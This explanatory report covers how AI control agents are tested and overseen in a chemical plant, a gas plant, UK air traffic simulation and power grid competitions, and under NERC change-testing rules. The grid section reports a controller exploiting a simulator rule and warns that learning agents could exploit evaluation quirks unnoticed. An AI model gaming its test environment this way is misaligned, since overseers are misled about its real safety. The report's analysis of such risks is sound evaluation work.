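Yokogawa's agent took over a job that operators had done by hand at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Waste heat from elsewhere in the plant warms the column, and steam supplies the rest of the heat. Operators adjusted two valves to use as much waste heat as possible while keeping the liquid in the column at the right level, and a change in the weather could upset the balance. Earlier attempts to automate the valves had failed, according to Yokogawa's slides *From Automation to Autonomy* (Chai, 2026).

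The agent uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Yokogawa (2022) describes an eighteen-month project with the plant's owner at the time, the materials company JSR. The engineers first built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the agent in it. According to Chai, training took only 30 to 40 learning cycles. The engineers then used past operating data to check whether the agent's control was stable and how it responded to problems.

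They then ran it on live data to check whether product quality stayed within specification and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an account of the project with interviews from the plant, explains that operators typed the agent's valve settings into the control system themselves. The agent was therefore in advisory mode, not shadow mode, and its choices were already affecting the butadiene.

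For closed-loop control, the engineers connected the agent to the plant's existing control system. They kept the interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, and planned what to do if the agent malfunctioned. The agent ran the valves continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and the products met the standards for shipment.

Yokogawa doesn't say who signed off each stage, but its list of roles gives a fair idea. JSR chose the problem, evaluated the agent's safety and considered what safety systems the plant needed. Yokogawa built and maintained the agent. The veteran operators' satisfaction was one of the checks before closed-loop control began. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry subsidised the project under an industrial-safety programme, which is not the same as approving it, and Yokogawa mentions no outside assessor. The managers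 who arranged the trial at the two companies had earlier served together on a committee that wrote guidelines for the ministry on judging the reliability of AI in plant safety. They knew the subject well but were hardly independent of each other or of the result.

Yokogawa's two accounts of the 35 days differ in tone. In its 2022 announcement, the company says that operators only had to monitor the agent and that basically no human intervention was necessary. In its later interviews, a member of the plant's staff remembers several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the agent, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not thought of. They evidently left it on, since the run was continuous. That may have been right, but an operator who phones for permission to use the fallback may use it too late, and a trial that aims for an unbroken run gives everybody a reason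 to delay stopping the agent.

The fallback for these valves is manual control, which may become harder to staff as experienced workers retire. ENEOS Materials, which took over the business from JSR in April 2022, has called these retirements a severe challenge for the industry.

### From field test to routine

The plant shut down for scheduled maintenance after the 35 days, and the trial then resumed. It went on for almost a year before the companies agreed in March 2023 to adopt the agent officially (Yokogawa, 2023). Adoption seems to have changed very little. The plant had been shipping products made under the agent's control since the first 35 days, and the announcement mentions no new limits, approvals or safeguards. Presumably the main change was that the companies now expected someone to justify stopping the agent rather than continuing to use it.

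A more important technical change had come eleven months earlier, and Yokogawa's accounts of it are hard to reconcile. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says the same control model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. According to the interviews, a new version with "even higher stability" began running in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day run. According to Chai's slides, there were no model changes or tuning, yet the model "learned new process dynamics" after a plant modification in the second year. These accounts might be consistent if they refer to different shutdowns, or if "the same model" means the same design with new parameter values.

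If the plant replaced the model in April 2022, the 35-day record is for an agent no longer in service. In the interviews, a member of staff says the current model is 100% reliable and that the team is building another one. Chai reported three years of full operation by July 2026. If the model stayed the same and never failed dangerously in that time, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about one dangerous failure a year. That is far from 100% reliability, though it may be good enough for two valves with interlocks behind them.

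### Several agents at a gas plant

Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm on a larger process. Gas plants use an amine solution to remove acidic gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from raw natural gas, then heat the solution with steam so it can be reused. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated agents were controlling this process at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The agents again learned in a simulator, and Yokogawa assessed their reliability before connecting them to the plant's control system and existing safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. Yokogawa doesn't say who approved each phase or what the agents had to achieve before it began.

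Several agents in one plant can affect each other, a difficulty that didn't arise with the column at Yokkaichi. When one agent changes a flow or a temperature, neighbouring sections have to respond, and their responses affect the section it controls. Testing an agent next to a section under conventional control therefore doesn't show how it will behave next to another agent. Adding agents in phases makes problems easier to trace, but each phase also weakens the evidence from the previous one because it changes the conditions under which the earlier agents were tested.

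Yokogawa called the project "commissioned" while a detailed evaluation was still going on, and its chief executive said the deployment proved the company was ready to lead the way to safe autonomous operation in energy plants. The Yokkaichi plant, by contrast, sold its output during what the companies called a field test. So the name of a stage doesn't reliably indicate whether the experiment is over. It would be more useful to know what result would make the operator switch the agent off for good, but Yokogawa doesn't specify this for either plant.

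### How far to trust the savings

All of the figures from working plants come from companies or their employees, and the comparisons behind them vary a great deal.

| Site | Reported saving | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centre, 2016 | 40% of cooling energy | Same site with recommendations off | Company post by Evans and Gao |
| Google data centres, 2018 | About 30% of energy per unit of cooling | Past performance | Company post by Gamble and Gao |
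| University and commercial building | About 9% and 13% of cooling-plant energy | Conventional control on alternate days | Preprint by Luo and colleagues |
| Yokkaichi chemical plant | 40% of the steam used to hold the column's level | Earlier manual control | Press release from Yokogawa |
| Fadhili gas plant | 10 to 15% of amine and steam, about 5% of power | No baseline given | Press release from Yokogawa |

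The sites are too different to rank fairly, but the largest savings come from the looser comparisons. At Yokkaichi, for example, a change in raw material or production rate could have affected steam use at the same time as the change of controller. An on-off trial there would have had to alternate the agent with human operators, who said they were learning new techniques from watching it. They would therefore have performed better on the "off" days, making the agent's advantage look smaller than it was.

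As peer-reviewed evidence, Yokogawa's 2022 announcement cites a 2018 conference paper and a 2020 article in the journal *Control Engineering Practice*. Both concern a simulated vinyl acetate plant. They support the claim that the algorithm can learn to control a complicated process, but not the claims about steam, quality or safety at Yokkaichi.

The technology has meanwhile moved from special projects into a regular commercial product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a press release in Japanese, announced a version of its main plant control system with AI functions as standard, including support for AI control, on sale from 19 November 2026. Yokogawa offers its control products to waterworks and power companies as well as chemical plants. A waterworks that bought the new version could learn little about its own pumps from three good years on a butadiene column,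 so it would have to repeat the slow middle stages of testing, with past records, live data and sceptical operators. It may be tempted to skip them because the feature came with the control system.

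## Air traffic control: AI agents tested on a copy of real airspace

Project Bluebird, a British research programme on AI for air traffic control, has spent years in those middle stages. Its partners are NATS, the UK's main air traffic control provider, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. When the project began, the University of Exeter said it aimed to produce the world's first AI system to control a section of airspace in live trials. *Project Bluebird*, NATS's page about the work, describes a more modest role for the agents, which would help and "potentially" advise controllers at some point in the future.

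The agents do the job of an en route controller, who directs aircraft between airports, mostly at high altitude. NATS divides the sky into blocks called sectors, and normally one controller gives the instructions in each. Every pair of aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The cooling agents could occasionally try an uncertain setting to learn from the result, but nobody would allow air traffic agents to experiment that way with real airliners.

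### How the twin works

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin of the 32 sectors that NATS runs from its London Area Control Centre. The team built it from records of over 20 million flights since 2016. The records include radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, and the instructions controllers gave to pilots. The team also adds weather data, but shows the agents only a forecast, not the "true" wind that the simulated aircraft fly through.

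For a test, the team picks one or more sectors for the agent to control. The twin replays the traffic everywhere else from historical or live data. Once an aircraft enters a sector the agent controls, the twin simulates its movement until it leaves the airspace.

The agent can send an aircraft straight to a waypoint, turn it, change its height or speed, or hand it over to the next sector. A simple software pilot carries out each instruction after a realistic delay, and the team can make the pilot misunderstand. The agent can't give some of the instructions that real controllers use. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) reports that the twin doesn't yet support holding patterns, and that it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as one to fly at exactly that speed.

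### Uncertainty in how aircraft move

A controller who tells a Boeing 737 to descend doesn't know exactly how fast it will come down. That depends on its weight, the airline's procedures, the wind and how promptly the pilots act. If every simulated 737 descended identically, an agent could learn to leave only enough room for that descent, which could be too little for a real aircraft.

The standard industry model, Eurocontrol's Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), works from an energy balance. Leaving out a temperature correction, it is

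rate of climb = (thrust − drag) × airspeed × f / weight

where f is the share of the spare energy that goes into height instead of speed. In a descent, drag exceeds thrust and the rate is negative. BADA gives a single answer for each type of aircraft. Bluebird's model keeps the equation but makes some of the inputs random. For a descending aircraft, drag at height h becomes

drag(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

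Here μ is the average drag curve for that type of aircraft, each φ is a typical way past flights departed from that average, and each α is the strength of that departure on this flight. When the twin creates an aircraft, it draws the α's at random from a distribution the team fitted to past flights. It treats airspeed in the same way, and in a climb it varies thrust instead of drag. The energy equation rules out physically absurd flights, so a simulated 737 can climb slowly or quickly, but not at a rate far beyond what a real one could reach.

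The digital twin models types of aircraft, not individual ones. If a particular 737 has descended slowly for three minutes, the twin doesn't yet use that to predict the plane's descent in the fourth minute.

### Trainee exams for agents

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two agents on exams from the first course that NATS gives its trainee controllers. Trainees spend five months on this course and must pass it before more advanced training, so a pass falls well short of a licence. The exams take place in a fictional sector called Medway, where aircraft move as they do in the training college's own simulator. The software used for the exams also models real sectors.

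Each agent controlled traffic in three thirty-minute exercises that its developers had not seen. An instructor watched and graded every run, and a separate assessor then decided whether the agent was satisfactory in four areas. The exam left out radio communication and "human factors", such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake. It also fixed the handover terms with neighbouring sectors in advance, so the agents had to meet those terms but not negotiate them.

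One agent, Hawk, follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, searches for the most efficient set of routes that meets the safety and handover requirements.

| Agent and exam date | Satisfactory in | Not satisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None of the four areas | All four areas |
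| Hawk, August 2025 | Coordination, planning, controlling | Safety |

A candidate must be satisfactory in all four areas, so neither agent passed. One reason was limited computing power. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview with the air navigation trade body CANSO, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so it could keep up with the exam, and that the agent then struggled with long-term planning.

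The developers used the examiners' comments to make Hawk detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. In the second round, every aircraft left the sector at its agreed height. But Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so Hawk probably took the same three twice, and some of its improvement may be specific to those exercises.

Falcon never let two aircraft get too close. Hawk also kept aircraft separated throughout, according to a comment that Carvell and colleagues don't tie to either round, but the same comment lists one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation. Trainees learn to ensure separation by giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows. If one aircraft has to climb towards another's path, the controller clears it to a level 1,000 feet below, rather than clearing it higher and planning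 to stop it later. An agent needs this habit at least as much as a person does, because pilots will keep following its last instructions if the software crashes.

Counting only losses of separation would have missed all of this. By the 3/t formula, Falcon's 90 minutes without a loss of separation are compatible with a rate as high as two an hour.

Carvell and colleagues don't publish trainees' grades on the same exercises, though they note that trainees should get mostly full marks. They asked at least seven instructors to each grade 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This agreement seems moderate, though Carvell and colleagues call it strong. The instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading people, so the agents' unfamiliar style doesn't seem to have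 confused them. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a plan to assess another Bluebird agent in a similar way.

### Live data, but no agent in the control room

The next step would be shadow mode. Aerospace America describes a plan for a 2026 experiment in which an agent receives aircraft positions and courses in real time. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues reported that the project had recently gained access to a live data stream. They were still developing the twin's ability to handle it, and the shadow trial was still a goal.

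It is unclear whether that trial has happened. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (March 2026) reports two prizes but doesn't mention a trial. Cannon refers to "the agent's live trial" in his interview, but he means the exams, which used simulated traffic.

There is also no sign that an agent's output has reached a controller handling real flights. Controllers and instructors have watched the agents only in simulation. NATS now uses the twin itself to help select new trainees, so job applicants may be the first people outside the project with much at stake in it.

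### A turn that nobody flies

Suppose that aircraft A and B are at the same height on crossing courses, each covering 8 nautical miles a minute, and will meet in six minutes. The agent, in shadow mode, tells A to turn 20 degrees right and pass behind B. The human controller instead leaves A alone and, a minute later, tells B to climb 2,000 feet. Either instruction would keep the aircraft apart, but the pilots hear only the controller. Two minutes after the agent's instruction, the real A is about 5.6 nautical miles from where the turn would have put it, which is more than the minimum distance required between two aircraft.

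The evaluators could keep giving the agent A's real position. The agent would then see A still on its old course and might order the turn again, or, once B has climbed, find no conflict left to resolve. The evaluators would end up with a long list of first instructions and no evidence of how any of them would have turned out.

They could instead let the simulator fly A through the turn while replaying B's real flight. But in the real flight, the human controller had B climb to avoid A, which has already turned away in the simulation. The two aircraft end up well apart partly because of that climb, so the agent gets credit for a separation it may not have achieved alone. In another case, the controller might turn B into the path of the simulated A, and the agent would get the blame.

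Bluebird's twin avoids this problem by simulating every aircraft in the agent's sector, including B. Both aircraft now respond to the agent, but neither is a real flight. Only their arrival in the sector comes from live data, and even that becomes doubtful after a while, because the neighbouring sector's controller decides how to hand over the next aircraft partly by looking at the real traffic. A similar problem arises when the simulated A leaves the agent's sector, because it flies into one full of replayed aircraft, whose controller does not know it is there.

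Once the agent's instructions differ from the controller's, the evaluation depends on the simulator. The trials in cooling plants didn't have this problem because real equipment carried out the agent's settings.

Evaluators can still learn a good deal from shadow mode. When the agent and the controller give the same instruction, a real aircraft follows it, so the outcome is real evidence, although they probably agree most often in easy cases. Disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the agent is wrong, as A and B show. Missed conflicts are easier to judge, because evaluators can check each case where the controller stepped in and the agent did nothing, and project both aircraft forward a few minutes to see whether they would have come too close. This also relies on the simulator, but only for those few minutes.

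A shadow trial would also show how an agent handles real inputs, including late radar updates and unfamiliar types of aircraft, and whether it can keep up with a busy sector. Speed is a reasonable concern because the developers once had to cut the software's planning short.

Shadow mode can't show how controllers would behave with the agent's advice in front of them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, an assurance case study, describes a hypothetical next stage in which the agent runs in advisory mode. It warns that controllers may drift from controlling to monitoring and lose the mental picture of the traffic that they would need to catch a bad recommendation within seconds. The case study also assumes that its agent has already passed the trainee exams, which neither Hawk nor Falcon had done.

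### Checking the twin against real flights

Keane and colleagues rest the case for trusting the twin on four claims, each of which depends on the one before it. The data must match the real world, the replay must match the data, the predicted flights must match the replay, and the connection to the agents must work properly. The first claim would fail, for example, if a controller said "descend when ready" and the system logged it by default as "descend now". The simulated aircraft would descend at once while the real one had waited, and the error might look like a flaw in the simulator's physics. The team uses the radar record to find out when the pilot began the descent, and relabels the instruction.

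Predicted flights drift away from real ones over time, so Keane and colleagues propose measuring the error over short intervals, either six seconds or the time from one instruction to the next. After each interval, they move the simulated aircraft back to the real one's position. This is a sensible way to find faults in the model, but it is weak support for a shadow trial, because once the agent has turned an aircraft off its real path, there is no longer a real flight to reset it to.

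Pepper and colleagues tested the model's average prediction on a week of descending Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft in this airspace. Its mean error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for BADA. That is a large improvement, but a constant error of that size would still put an aircraft 1,000 feet from its predicted height in under two minutes. The test week began on 1 July 2019, and Keane and colleagues report that the training data came from July to September 2019, so the model may have been trained on some of the test flights.

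The random version of the model is meant to cover such errors by producing a realistic spread of flights. The simulated and real distributions of the time a 737-800 takes to finish its descent differ by about 32 seconds on average. Whether that is close enough depends on the use, and Keane and colleagues have set no pass mark for this comparison. They explicitly do not yet claim to have assured the twin, even for training and testing agents.

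A better test for this purpose would start the twin at a past moment, feed in the instructions that controllers gave over the next twenty minutes, and never correct the aircraft's positions. The team did much the same for the exam sector using trainees' recorded instructions, and the average horizontal errors were about a quarter of a nautical mile. But in that test the twin was only being compared with another simulator, which has no unknown aircraft weights or hesitant pilots.

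Even a twenty-minute test would use human instructions, because the records contain no others. Falcon tends to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable ones that instructors teach. The more an agent's instructions differ from a controller's, the less useful the records are for confirming that the twin correctly predicts their effects.

### What regulators would want before live use

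The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) regulates air traffic control and recommends structured safety arguments like those Keane and colleagues are building. For AI, Keane and colleagues mostly use guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and they expect the CAA's guidance to be similar. EASA sorts AI into three levels: systems that assist a person, systems that work in a team with a person, and systems that act with little or no supervision. They place Bluebird's agents between the second and third levels.

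By their account of EASA's guidance, developers would have to define the conditions in which a system may operate and show that its data cover them. The system would need to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions and warn when they are no longer reliable. It would also have to keep logs that investigators can use and explain its decisions at a level that suits the reader. For a controller with only seconds to act, it could highlight the aircraft that led to a turn rather than display the agent's whole decision tree.

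EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both regard learning in real time as incompatible with current certification. A cooling agent that retrains every day would be hard to certify under similar rules. The agent in the case study keeps a fixed policy throughout its trial.

Pepper and colleagues found no detailed published standards for machine learning or digital twins in air traffic management, and the case study says the UK has no established route for approving an agent like the one it describes. Its imagined trial has a dedicated safety officer, observers from the CAA and a board with the power to stop it, but the case study says the board would have no precedent for deciding when to do so. It is also unclear whether regulators would assess the agent and the twin separately or together. Separate assessments might not reveal that an agent looked safe only because it had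 learned to exploit a quirk of the twin.

The FAA, meanwhile, is bringing AI into live operations for a different job. KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) reports on SMART, a tool that recommends routes and schedules to the traffic managers who plan the flow of flights, while controllers still keep aircraft apart. A bad recommendation is more likely to cause delays or a crowded sector than an immediate risk of collision, so there is a better case for starting in advisory mode. The rollout will begin with a pilot project at three airports around Washington. Don Beyer, a congressman whose district includes one of them, objected to the FAA using his constituents as "guinea pigs". Phillip Buckendorf, who runs the company building SMART, says "the machine never makes a decision". That is a fair description of advisory mode, but it doesn't address Beyer's objection, because real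 passengers will fly the routes that managers accept, and the pilot project is partly a test of whether those routes are good.

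## The power grid: simulators, change testing and vendor updates

The French transmission operator RTE has released a power grid simulator called Grid2Op that anyone can use, whereas Project Bluebird built its digital twin for one provider's airspace. RTE also started a series of competitions in Grid2Op called Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN). *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) describes the aim as moving towards agents that could run real networks. All the competition results so far come from simulation. A North American utility that wanted to go beyond simulation would also have to follow rules on testing changes, which regulators wrote with ordinary software in mind.

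### Running a simulated grid for a week

A transmission network carries electricity at high voltage from power stations to the substations that supply towns and factories. Each line can carry only so much current before it overheats. If a line stays overloaded for too long, protective equipment disconnects it, and its power moves to the remaining lines. Suppose line A carries 100 megawatts, and line B carries 80 and has a limit of 120. Engineers estimate the effect of losing A as

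new flow on B = old flow on B + L × old flow on A

where L is the share of A's power that shifts to B. If L is 0.5, B ends up with 130 megawatts and may disconnect in turn. A chain of these failures can black out a region.

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 competition, which drew over 300 participants. The agent had to keep every customer supplied for a simulated week, in 2,016 steps of five minutes. It could change the output of power stations, which is expensive, or the topology of the network, which is cheap. For example, it could split a substation into two electrically separate halves so that power took a different route. It had more than 70,000 such moves to choose from, and had to wait before using the same piece of equipment again. On one of the two tracks, a program called the opponent disconnected heavily loaded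 lines at random times. The other track tested agents on unfamiliar mixes of renewable and conventional power.

Each week was scored from −100 to 100. An immediate blackout scored −100, doing as well as an agent that does nothing scored 0, and reaching the end of the week scored 80. The last 20 points were for cutting operating costs, and no agent earned any.

A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu, with no background in power systems, won both tracks. On the track with an opponent, its agent averaged 59 points, while an expert system written by the organisers scored about 25. Baidu trained its agent by reinforcement learning, but the results on the other track suggest that learning wasn't essential. Baidu scored 51, and the runner-up scored 49 with a simple expert system that tried out a list of 200 suitable moves in the simulator. All of the top ten agents on each track also checked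 their moves in the simulator before making them. Even the best agents failed to finish nine of the 24 weeks with the opponent, almost all in winter, when demand is higher.

The 2026 edition is part of AI4RealNet, a European project on AI for real networks. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry that completed 189 of 208 weeks in the final test, on a network with 186 lines and 62 generators. It made 99% of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds. It relies on search and optimisation rather than a trained model, so it is an AI agent only in a loose sense. The team tried adding learned parts in three places, but none gave a detectable improvement, and one performed worse after training than before.

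### What Grid2Op leaves out

One of the entry's tactics works only because of a competition rule. The opponent can attack 22 lines in three regions, but it cancels an attack if any of those lines in the targeted region is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore kept one of these lines switched off in each region when the network wasn't too heavily loaded. They measured the effect on 764 practice weeks.

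| Controller | Weeks completed | Attacks that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 706 | 62 |
| Without switching lines off in advance | 679 | 2,378 |
| Does nothing | 152 | 1,226 |
| Only reconnects lines | 92 | 3,513 |

The tactic accounts for only a small part of the result, since without it the controller still completed 89% of the weeks, under far more attacks. The last two rows are more worrying. Putting a line back into service is normally a sensible repair, but here it did worse than doing nothing because it exposed the region to attack again. A real storm can bring down a second line whether or not the first is out, and an operator who has already switched off another has fewer lines left to carry the power. Krame Kadurha and colleagues found the rule, used it openly and warned that an attacker free to choose its targets could exploit the missing lines. An agent that learns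 by trial and error could adopt the same tactic without its developers noticing.

Grid2Op also leaves out some of the physics. It calculates where power flows once the network has settled after each change, so *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) classes work of this kind as steady-state control. On a real grid, voltage and frequency can swing for several seconds after a large line disconnects, and generators may shut down before the flows settle. A move that looks safe at the simulator's next five-minute step might therefore fail on a real grid before then.

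The agents also have unusually good information. In the 2020 competition they saw the complete state of the network at every step, whereas a real control room has to estimate part of it from meters that can fail. *RL2Grid* (2025) describes Grid2Op's data on demand and generation as realistic but "under ideal conditions". When an agent tests a move before making it, it uses the same model of the network that then determines the outcome. On a real network, the agent's model might contain an outdated limit for a line, so its check could pass a move that exceeds the line's actual limit.

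Most of this research has put one agent in charge of a whole network. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) introduced a version for several agents because different operators often control different parts of a real grid. Two agents could each protect their own lines by pushing power onto the other's, and a test with one agent wouldn't reveal this. Marot and colleagues point out that users can replace Grid2Op's built-in physics with an industrial simulator. That would make the network more realistic, but it wouldn't add bad measurements or neighbouring operators.

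### From competitions to control rooms

No published trial appears to show a competition agent controlling a real network or advising operators in a live control room. The organisers were aiming for an assistant rather than full autonomy, as proposed in *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020). *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) warned that the AI of the time wasn't robust or trustworthy enough for high-stakes decisions in real time. Marot and colleagues also expected a system that recommends actions, and compared it to Google's data-centre cooling. In the post they cite for this comparison, Google's engineers described moving from recommendations to direct control.

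European work on real networks seems to have got furthest with decisions that people make a day ahead. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) cites GridOptions, a tool that proposes topology changes to prevent overloads the next day. A planner has hours to check a proposal with established software and can drop it if the weather forecast changes, whereas an operator who gets advice while a line is overheating may have only minutes. A good record with GridOptions would therefore be evidence that it chooses suitable topology changes, but little evidence of how operators would handle an agent's advice in an emergency. Shadow mode wouldn't fill this gap, because the operators wouldn't see the advice.

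### Testing changes under CIP-010

A North American utility that wanted an agent in its control room would have to comply with the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. CIP-010 covers changes to computer systems. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (March 2026) approved a new version, CIP-010-5, along with ten other standards. The main purpose was to let utilities run several virtual computers on one physical machine.

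The new version becomes mandatory in 2028. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the date as 1 April, but the formula it quotes points to 1 July, the start of the first quarter to begin at least 24 months after 26 May 2026. Utilities can adopt the new version as early as November 2026. Until they do, they remain under CIP-010-4, which relies on a baseline, a record of details such as the software versions on each system. A change that departs from the baseline triggers its rules.

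NERC's *CIP-010-5* drops the baseline and instead requires a utility to authorise any change that affects how a cyber security control behaves, such as a password rule or the logging of security events. This applies to systems in NERC's high-impact and medium-impact categories. For high-impact systems, which include those in the largest control centres, the utility must also test the change before it goes live, except in certain emergencies.

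The utility can run this test either in a test environment that "minimizes differences" with the live system or on the live system itself, in a way that "minimizes adverse effects". If it uses a test environment, it has to document how that environment differs from the live one and what it did to account for the differences. The standard explicitly permits tests on the computers that help run the grid, and sets no numerical limit on adverse effects. This is reasonable for a system that the utility can't copy well, but it leaves a lot to the utility's judgement.

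The L2RPN entry shows why the duty to write down differences matters. Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller uses factors like L, which change whenever a line or substation changes. The same code ran in simulations on the team's own computers and on the competition's platform. On the team's computers, it recalculated the factors for the current network, but on the platform it kept using the values for the initial network because it read them from a copy that the platform never updated.

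However, the utility only has to show that the change doesn't harm the security controls required by two other standards, CIP-005 and CIP-007. CIP-010-5 doesn't require the utility to check whether the system still makes good decisions about electricity. An agent could start recommending dangerous switching and still pass the test, as long as its passwords and logs worked.

### When the vendor changes the model

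An agent might advise operators in a high-impact control room through a program on the utility's computers. The program sends the state of the grid to a model on the vendor's servers and displays the reply. If the vendor replaces the model, the agent's recommendations can change even though the utility's program still has the same version number, patches and network connections.

Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 post by Keirsten Brager, warns that a vendor's update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing the CIP-010 baseline, so the utility's process for approving changes may never start. Brager also mentions vendors who add features to software the utility approved long before, and employees who connect an approved tool to data it didn't previously use. Ampyx Cyber is a consultancy, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but its argument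 seems right under the old version of the standard, because Tuesday's update doesn't change a baseline that lists only what is on the utility's own computers.

A defender of the standard could reply that CIP-010-5 has already fixed the problem. The new version is based on behaviour rather than a list of software, and NERC's examples of changes that may qualify include software updates. Each utility defines which changes count, so it could decide that a new model always does. It could also classify the vendor's model as part of its control system, since the agent can't work without the model. Tuesday's change would then be a software update to a system that the standard covers, and the utility would be at fault for not controlling it.

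This is a good reply for an agent that does security work. If the agent also decides which security alerts reach staff, a new model changes the behaviour of a security control, and the utility has to authorise and test it. But an agent that only advises on power flows isn't a security control. The new model may recommend disconnecting a different line while every password, firewall and log works as before. Even if the utility classified the model as part of its control system, it could argue that no security control had changed. A cautious utility might test the update anyway, but the phrase "as defined by the Responsible Entity" also lets a less cautious one choose definitions that don't require a test. Brager's conclusion therefore still holds under the new version of the standard, but the reason is now that the standard covers security rather than the quality of decisions.

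The reply also assumes that the utility knows about the update, but a utility can't test a change in advance if the vendor makes it without notice. NERC requires utilities to look for unauthorised changes to high-impact systems at least every 35 days, but only "per system capability". This phrase excuses a utility when its system can't do what a rule requires, and a utility might invoke it for a hosted model whose version the vendor doesn't disclose. FERC was concerned that utilities would grant themselves such exceptions without oversight, so it ordered NERC to set criteria for the phrase and to make utilities report when they use it. The rule on testing changes before they go live doesn't contain this exception.

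*Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, says that cloud services may widen utilities' duties to manage supplier risks. An article on the legal site Mondaq (2026) says that the CIP rules on access, changes and vulnerabilities may be hard to meet when AI models change often or run with little human oversight.

A utility can deal with much of this in its contract by requiring the vendor to give notice of each new model and keep the old one available until the new one passes the utility's own tests. To check on the vendor, it could also send the agent the same 200 recorded grid situations every night and compare the answers. If an update changed one recommendation in 50, this check would have about a 2% chance (0.98²⁰⁰) of missing it. If the update changed only one in 1,000, the chance would be about 82%, and those rare cases might be the dangerous ones.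 Comparing answers is also harder if a language model words them differently each time. Still, the check costs little to run and looks for changes in the agent's decisions, which CIP-010 doesn't require.

### Planning studies and real-time operation

Agents are much easier to introduce in planning. In 2026, Amazon's cloud company AWS announced a service in which agents help with interconnection studies, which determine whether a network can take a new power station or a large new customer. T&D World reports that AWS developed it with Duke Energy, one of the largest utilities in the United States. The agents prepare the data and coordinate the study's steps. The engineers' existing simulation software does the calculations, and the engineers make the final decisions.

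AWS says that the agents cut the time for preparing data at Duke from about two weeks to hours. T&D World gives no error rate or figure for the time engineers spend checking the agents' work. The saving is small compared with the time projects wait to connect. Projects that entered operation in 2025 had spent a median of more than five years in the queue, and at the end of that year more than 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting to connect to US networks. If preparing data delays every study, though, saving two weeks on each could add up, especially when utilities are short of qualified engineers.

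The agent is more separate from the grid here than in any of the control-room designs, because it produces a study and does not need to send commands to equipment. An engineer who doubts a result can run the study again. The vendor manages these agents too, so the model might change between studies, but engineers could repeat an old study and compare the results before relying on the new model.

The arrangement can still lead to a bad decision. If an agent enters the wrong limit for a line, the simulation software will use that number, and the output will look normal. An engineer with a long queue of studies may approve it. The utility might then connect a power station to lines that can't carry its output, or charge the owner for unnecessary upgrades. Neither mistake would cause an immediate blackout, but the power station may already be built by the time anyone finds the error. Planning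 engineers have time to check the inputs, and the safety of the arrangement depends on whether they do.

In real-time operation, the operator has to judge the advice before the overload spreads, and can't rerun events. Saving time matters more there, and a computer can compare hundreds of moves in the time a person takes to consider one. But an operator with only seconds to check a recommendation provides less protection than an engineer with a week, even if both can formally reject it. "Engineers decide" is therefore a stronger safeguard at Duke than it would be in a control room.

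### State inquiries and trading rules

State commissions regulate the service and prices of most US utilities. According to Mondaq, no state commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations as of August 2026. Arizona had opened an inquiry and asked electric, gas and water utilities how they used AI in forecasting, buying power and planning.

New York followed in September, when its Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and disclose their AI policies, as Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports. The commission will compare these policies with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. It is worried about growing dependence on systems that may invent facts, have the wrong settings or suffer from "functional brittleness". The order does not tell utilities how to test an agent. So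 far it only requests information, although Utility Dive's headline calls it an audit.

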